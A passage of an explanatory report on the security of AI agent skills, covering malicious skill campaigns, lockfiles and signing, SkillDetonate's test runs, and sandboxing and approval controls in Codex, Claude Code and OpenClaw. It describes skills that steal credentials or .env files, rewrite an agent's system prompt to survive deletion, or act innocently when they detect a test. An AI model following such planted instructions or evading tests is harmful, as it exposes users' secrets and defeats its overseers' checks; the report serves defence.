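| A popular collection accepted the skill | Hoppe traced the submission and its review, and found the file in the collection |
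| The skill's own files contained no malicious code | Hoppe read the main file and found none |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents | skills.sh displays 27,500 installs |
| Some of the agents were on corporate accounts | None |
| The company could have taken full control of every agent | None |

The install count makes the figure of 26,000 agents plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the same person can install a skill twice and an installed skill may never run. AIR Security counted agents by the messages its script sent back, and only the company has those records. The company was also about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills. The Hacker News and Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, both treat the figure as unconfirmed. Li and colleagues state as fact that the researchers "obtained control of more than 26,000 agents", although the script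 only collected an email address.

### How many skills depend on outside instructions

Li and colleagues report that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills (12.5%) refer to untrusted outside sources of instructions, and that these skills have been installed 6.7 million times. They attribute the survey to AIR Security, so this figure also comes from a company that sells a solution to the problem. The survey counts any skill that takes instructions from a source that might later change, even if the source never does, so it measures exposure rather than attacks.

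*50 percent of skills include external packages and urls*, from another security company, PromptArmor, gives a much higher share, 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills. PromptArmor counted any outside package or address, while AIR Security counted only sources of instructions. A skill could therefore be included in PromptArmor's figure just because it links to a licence or a company's home page. Neither figure measures how often an outside page has turned malicious after someone approved the skill.

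### Pinning, updates and names

Package registries such as npm, which distributes JavaScript code, have already had to deal with many of these problems. *skills registry threat models* (2026) compares the defences of package registries and skill registries. It finds that many package registry defences would also work for skill registries, but that few skill registries have adopted them.

A modern npm lockfile records each package's version and a hash of its contents. If someone substitutes a different file under the same version number, the installer detects the mismatch. For skills, "version" tends to mean whatever is on the main branch of a code repository at download. Some tools keep a lockfile, but it typically records only the skill's name and version. Registries often compute a hash for each file when an author publishes a skill, but the user's lockfile does not include it.

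Updates widen the consent gap because the user's approval applies to a skill's name rather than its files. Many tools update skills automatically at the next launch without prompting the user again, even if the new version requires access to another secret. Li and colleagues propose tying approval to a hash of the files, so that any change would need fresh approval. They suggest asking only when the skill's behaviour changes by more than some threshold, because users would tire of constant prompts. It isn't clear how software would measure that, since changing a few characters in a web address could greatly alter what a skill does.

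*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a firmer rule. A loaded skill would stay fixed for the whole session, and an agent would need a person's approval to edit one. The harness would log the skill's hash before and after the edit, and the changed skill would have to pass verification again before the next session. This would catch an agent that rewrites an approved skill on the user's machine, but it wouldn't detect a change to an outside page.

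If a registry releases the names of deleted skills after a fixed period, an attacker can also register one of those names and publish a skill under the old version number. A user whose lockfile records only the name and version would then receive the attacker's files. Package registries began retiring names permanently after such incidents.

Some package managers also impose a cooldown of 24 to 72 hours before installing a new release. That would have given defenders enough time to spot both malicious PyPI packages in the Zenity campaign. It would only have delayed the altered skills, which went unnoticed for three weeks. It would have had no effect on AIR Security's page, because editing a web page doesn't create a new release.

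### What signing can establish

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) finds that skill registries offer no signing and at most check who owns the namespace, the part of a skill's name that identifies its publisher. However, *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile* reports that version 1.0 of OWASP's list of skill risks, released on 17 August 2026, came with working code for signing and pinning.

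Signing would help most when someone without an honest author's key tampers with that author's skill. It would have helped less in the Zenity campaign, because the attacker owned the lookalike organisation and could have signed every version, including the harmful ones. The signature would have correctly identified the lookalike as the publisher. To stop the imitation, a registry would also have to check who is entitled to use the Paperclip name. Li and colleagues recommend combining signatures with verified ownership of names.

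The attacker's second PyPI package shows the same limit. Its public source code was a harmless decoy. An automated GitHub process logged in to PyPI through an accepted identity system, then published a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. The package was malicious even though the record of its origin was genuine.

### Removing copies that users already have

GitHub and Vercel, the company that runs skills.sh, took down the Zenity campaign's skills quickly. Copies could remain in other repositories, on aggregator sites and on users' machines, and those outside the two companies' reach were harder to deal with. The seven copies of the setup guide were all in the same repository, so deleting it removed them together, although Li and colleagues say that having seven made removal harder because taking down one left the others reachable.

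Li and colleagues contrast a skill with a package that software fetches from an authoritative source every time it runs. That exaggerates the advantage of package registries, because an installed npm package also stays on the developer's machine after npm removes its listing. Package users do have better warning systems. A public database of malicious releases lists both of the attacker's PyPI packages, and security tools can compare such entries with the packages on a company's machines. *skills registry threat models* notes that no skill registry has the kind of registered identifier these tools need.

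Zenity Labs published hashes of altered skills so that defenders could search for them, but a hash matches only exact copies. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, a user who finds a copy also has to delete it by hand. The article describes another skill with instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the skill would return after deletion. Blocking withdrawn skills automatically would require each agent to check a list of them before loading a skill, and the current specification defines no such list.

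Skills that depend on an outside server are easier to disable remotely. If a hosting company takes down a malicious page, every copy of the skill that relies on it loses its instructions at once. A company that blocks the Zenity attacker's domain stops copied setup guides from downloading the credential stealer, even on machines where nobody has found the skill. The skill files can stay in circulation much longer. In September, Hoppe found AIR Security's skill still in the GitHub collection, three months after the company had revealed what it was.

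## How isolation, permissions and monitoring limit a skill

Some malicious skills will get past review, and others will become harmful after it. Isolation, permissions and monitoring can limit the damage without interpreting a skill's text. They restrict or record what an agent does when it follows the skill, so an attacker gains little by rewording an instruction.

### Running a skill to see what it does

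Detonation means running a suspect skill in isolation and observing its effects. Security companies have long tested suspicious programs this way, but skills are harder to test because the agent may skip the harmful step, and stolen data can pass through the model's context window, where ordinary monitoring tools cannot follow it.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a tool that tracks such data with labels. Suppose it tests a malicious version of the deployment skill that has the agent send the project's .env file to a stranger. SkillDetonate runs an ordinary agent in a container and records the requests that the agent's programs make to the operating system. When the agent opens .env, it receives a marker such as #data7 instead of the passwords. That marker exists nowhere else, so if the agent later puts #data7 in an upload command, the text must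 have come from .env.

A script can transform data before sending it, so SkillDetonate also records which programs read which files. Once a program has read .env, the tool treats everything the program writes as sensitive, even if the program has compressed or encrypted it. SkillDetonate raises an alarm if data it treats as sensitive reaches a server that isn't on an approved list. It also raises one if the skill leads the agent to write outside approved folders, or to install or run a program from an untrusted source.

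A skill can also write new instructions for the agent while it runs, which a scan before installation would miss. SkillDetonate watches the skill's folder for new instruction files and has the same agent follow them, so it can observe their effects too.

The researchers tested the tool on 150 synthetic attacks from *SkillJect*, each in its original form and two disguised ones. It detected 97% of them on average and flagged three of 150 harmless cases, or 2%. They then removed two of its features in turn:

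| Version of SkillDetonate | Attacks detected | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without data labels | 95.8% | 16.0% |
| Without following new instructions | 74.7% | 0.7% |

The labels mainly protect honest authors. Without them, the tool can't distinguish a skill that reads a password file and contacts its usual service from one that sends the passwords away.

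The researchers tested SkillDetonate on 622 of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from public sources, keeping only those whose harmful effect they could reproduce on Linux. It detected 87% of the 622. If it would have missed all 81 of the others, its rate on the full collection would be about 77%. Cisco's scanner did better on the 622 skills in their original form, detecting 98.6%, but disguises cut its rate to about 10%. The same disguises had little effect on SkillDetonate.

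### What a test run misses

In most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't act on it. Other missed skills needed a server that had gone offline or an account that the researchers hadn't set up, and a few exceeded the 15-minute limit. A user's agent might well follow an instruction that the test agent ignored. Ji and colleagues suggest training a dedicated agent to carry out every branch of a skill's instructions, much as malware analysts force a program to run code paths it would not normally take.

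Attackers can also design a skill to behave well during testing, for instance by having the agent consider whether it is in a test environment. Realistic environments and repeated runs with varied requests make this evasion harder, but the researchers accept that no test is guaranteed to trigger every hidden behaviour.

A test also cannot reveal changes made after it runs, such as when AIR Security later replaced the page its skill linked to. SkillDetonate would probably also fail to flag the skill that falsifies malaria figures, because a false answer neither leaks labelled data nor changes a protected file.

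Truong-Le and colleagues use a more cautious test run, in which the agent skips dangerous actions and records what it skipped and why. This is safer for the testers but produces weaker evidence. The agent may report that it refused to send a password when the skill contained no instruction to send one, so their system looks for the matching instruction in the skill's files. The researchers warn that one clean run does not establish that a skill is benign.

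Speed is less of an obstacle. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of 500 new skills a day for the major platforms, which one machine could test in about 21 hours.

### How many alarms would be correct

As with Truong-Le and colleagues' system, the share of SkillDetonate's alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. If $p$ is the proportion of skills that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

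$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a registry tests 100,000 skills with $d = 0.97$ and $f = 0.02$. The table sets $p$ first to the 0.16% that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in two registries, then to the 11.9% that Koi Security found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc.

| Malicious skills | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
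|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (0.16%) | 155 | 1,997 | 7% |
| 11,900 (11.9%) | 11,543 | 1,762 | 87% |

The same tool would be reliable enough to block skills automatically during a mass upload of malicious skills, but at other times reviewers would have to clear about 13 harmless skills it had flagged for each malicious one.

Even the 7% is uncertain, because the false-alarm rate is based on only three errors in 150 cases. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%, so the share of correct alarms at the lower prevalence would be anywhere from 3% to 27%. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 150 cases were three versions of the same 50 skills.

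A registry could raise the share of correct alarms by detonating only the skills that a cheaper scanner has flagged. Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as this first filter. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' study, 157 (3.7%) of the 4,287 skills that matched a suspicious pattern were malicious. At that rate, about 65% of SkillDetonate's alarms would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because harmless skills that look suspicious to a scanner are also more likely to behave suspiciously when they run. As with hybrid scanners, any malicious skill the first filter missed would not be detonated.

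### Limits on a running agent

Detonation happens before anyone relies on a skill. Other controls apply while the agent is working, and most need no change to the skill specification.

| Control | What it can stop | Useful work it can break | Does the specification need to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Changes to files outside the project | Package installation and some developer tools | No |
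| Restricted network destinations | Uploads to unapproved servers | Skills that use a new service | No |
| Separate credentials | Misuse of the user's other accounts | Skills that expect the user's own logins | No |
| Per-skill permissions | Actions the skill didn't request | Skills whose needs vary with the task | Yes, if the limits are to work in every agent |
| Confirmation of risky actions | Actions the user recognises as wrong | Long tasks that run unattended | No |
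| Integrity checks | Unapproved changes to skills, settings and memory | Self-updating skills and agents that learn | Not for local checks |

### Sandboxing and the current defaults

A sandbox limits the files a program can reach and the network connections it can make. The operating system usually enforces these limits, which also apply to any program the first one starts. In Cato Networks' ransomware demonstration, one approval covered a script and everything the script downloaded. A sandbox without network access would have prevented the download. Even if the sandbox had allowed network access, the ransomware could have encrypted only the files the sandbox let it change.

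The main agents differ considerably in which controls they enable. The table is based on the developers' own documentation. For Claude Code and OpenClaw, the last three rows apply only after the user enables the sandbox.

| | Codex | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No | No |
| Files that commands can change | The current project, except protected folders | The current project, except Claude Code's settings | A separate workspace |
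| Files that commands can read | Most files the user can read | Most files the user can read, including SSH keys | Those in the container and the separate workspace |
| Network access | Off | A prompt for each new domain | Off |

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex has broad read access because compilers and other tools depend on files outside the project. A stricter rule would break many ordinary tasks, but this access may also let commands read API keys stored elsewhere on the machine. With the network off, a malicious skill could read a key but not upload it directly. Users can also block particular files, which OpenAI recommends for local secrets.

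According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has prohibited this. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. It covers only commands and the programs they start. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that users who want the same limits on built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks have to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or container. A skill can define its own hooks, which the sandbox for commands doesn't cover.

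OpenClaw's sandbox is the strictest of the three when enabled, but by default OpenClaw runs its tools directly on the host machine. TechSpot reported that sandboxing was still off by default in OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August 2026.

Strict settings interfere with ordinary work. In OpenClaw's sandbox, package installations fail because there is no network, and the standard container lacks Node, the program that many JavaScript skills need. Anthropic notes that Docker can't run in Claude Code's sandbox and that some cloud tools fail there on Macs. It suggests excluding such tools from the sandbox, but a malicious skill can then use them without the sandbox's limits. Developers can avoid many of these exceptions by giving the agent a separate virtual machine, but they then have to recreate their working environment there.

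### Approved destinations and separate credentials

A skill that publishes websites can't work offline, so its user has to allow at least some network access. Codex can limit that access to approved domains. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the setup for the company's own staff, in which the agent can reach expected destinations, can't reach prohibited ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, calls control of outgoing connections the most underrated safeguard for agents.

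The list works best when it is short and specific, since approving a site as broad as GitHub would still let stolen data be sent out through it. Anthropic also warns that its standard filter checks only the name of the requested server, so a program may be able to disguise which server it is contacting. A company can add its own proxy to inspect the traffic, but this takes more setup and gives employees less privacy.

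Asking users to approve each new domain also relies on their judgement, and AIR Security's domain could have passed a quick check before the company replaced the page.

Separate credentials limit what an attacker gains if data does get out. The deployment skill needs a key that can publish one website, not the developer's personal login, which might also open the customer database. If the agent has only that key, an attacker who steals it can damage the website but can't read the customer records.

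The products handle secrets differently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. OpenClaw doesn't pass the host machine's environment variables, where programs often keep keys, into its sandbox. Claude Code passes them into its sandbox by default, including any credentials they contain, although a setting can remove Anthropic's and cloud providers' keys.

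OpenClaw 2.0 masks credentials so that they never enter the model's context, according to TechSpot. @IT's *OpenClawが事実上の「2.0」にアップデート、1.6万PRでAIエージェントを「使う」から「育てる」へ* reports that it can also restrict a protected secret to particular servers. A skill could then use the publishing key with the hosting company but not send it elsewhere. Someone still has to create a key with limited access for each service, and some services offer only keys with broad access.

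### Permissions for each skill

A sandbox usually applies to the whole agent, so an image converter gets the same network access as a deployment skill. Per-skill permissions would let the user give them different access. The allowed-tools field can't do this reliably because products interpret it in conflicting ways.

*SkillGuard* (2026) adapts Android's permission system to skills. Each skill has a manifest listing the permissions it requests, and the framework checks which of these the user has granted before the skill acts. If the converter has no network permission, the framework blocks its upload, regardless of where the instruction came from.

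A manifest can still allow too much. A presentation skill may have a legitimate reason to upload files, because some users want to share their slides, but that doesn't justify an upload when the user only asked for new sales figures. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore ties permissions to the task, allowing a sensitive action only if the user's request permits it and the task requires it. This would block the unrequested backup. But software then has to interpret what the user wants, which brings back some of the uncertainty of judging intent.

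*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes another design, which checks that a permission belongs to the exact version of the skill now in use, including all its dependencies.

Any such system must also identify which skill is responsible for an action. This is easy if the agent runs a script from the skill's folder, but if the model has read two skills and then issues an ordinary upload command, the harness can't attribute the command to either with certainty. Running each skill in its own sub-agent, as Docker's product can, avoids much of the problem but makes it harder for skills to work together.

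A product can adopt per-skill permissions on its own. For one manifest to work across all agents, the specification would have to define the permissions and require products to enforce them. Thousands of existing skills would also need manifests, and a product that refused to run skills without them would be unable to run most of the skills now available.

Some convenience features weaken permission controls. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes an optional setting that automatically approves any program named by a known skill. With the setting on, the skill's author can influence which programs run without a prompt. OpenClaw advises people who want strict control to leave it off.

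### Asking before risky actions

A harness can also require the user's approval before an action that is hard to undo. By default, Codex needs approval to edit files outside the project or use the network. Claude Code's sandbox has a mode that runs most commands without approval, but it still prompts the user before a command deletes their home folder. As of May 2026, OpenClaw ran commands on the host machine without approval unless the user tightened the settings. Its July documentation no longer describes this as the default.

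Asking the user to confirm an action works only if the prompt appears and the user can judge it. OpenAI's Codex always asks before using an outside tool labelled as destructive, but the tool itself supplies the label. A user who has seen many reasonable requests may also approve the next one without reading it.

Codex can send requests to a second agent for review to reduce the number of approval prompts. The reviewer checks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive actions. If the review fails because of an error, Codex blocks the request. But Codex sends the reviewer only actions that already need approval, so a skill that alters files inside the project doesn't trigger a review.

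OpenClaw tries to ensure that the command it runs is the one the user approved. It records the exact command and, for a script, the file involved. If the file changes between approval and execution, OpenClaw refuses to run it. This check covers only that short period on the user's own machine, so an approved script can still download something else after it starts.

### Protecting settings, skills and memory

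The agent's own files need separate protection because a change to them can remain after the skill is removed. In its default sandbox, Codex can't change the project folders .git, .codex and .agents, which hold version-control data, Codex settings and shared skills. A malicious skill therefore can't use a sandboxed command to add a hook or rewrite another skill in those folders. Claude Code similarly blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings files.

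OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of protected items do not include AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which hold standing instructions. Agents often have good reason to update these files, so making them read-only would break a useful feature. A company could instead use software to compare the files with approved copies and have someone review any differences before the next session.

Memory is harder to check because it is supposed to change. @IT reports that OpenClaw 2.0 can automatically save lessons from past work and apply skills the user has approved, though it doesn't rewrite the user's own skills without permission. An alarm for each edit would soon be useless in a file that changes every day. Recording which skill and request led to each entry would help more, because someone who removes a malicious skill could then find the entries it left behind.

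Hash checks suit skill folders better, since most skills rarely change. Ji and colleagues suggest recording a skill's hash when it passes a scan and checking that hash before every run. This would catch a skill that rewrites itself after the scan, but it would also break skills that legitimately update themselves, and it would miss a skill that was already malicious when it passed.

Companies also need a record of what happened. OpenAI lets them export Codex's approval decisions and the results of its tool calls, with the text of prompts removed unless they choose to keep it. The export is off by default, so a company has to enable it before an incident to have a record of it.

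### Access that the task needs

Even in a well-configured sandbox, an agent can do some harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters a code-formatting tool in the project folder, where the agent can write freely. If the developer's editor runs that tool on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox. The developer might not notice the change, because version-control software often ignores the folder containing the tool.

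An agent that can read and write email combines untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside world, a combination Thoughtworks calls the "lethal trifecta", using Willison's term. Without email access the agent can't manage the inbox, which is why Thoughtworks describes sandboxing as a choice about what the user is willing to lose.

The skill that secretly copies sales emails to an outsider would pass most of these controls, because it is meant to send email and uses the approved service and the right credentials. A prompt that displayed every recipient might expose it if the user read the list each time. The company could also limit the skill to known customers, but then the sales team couldn't use it to write to new ones, which is much of what they need it for.
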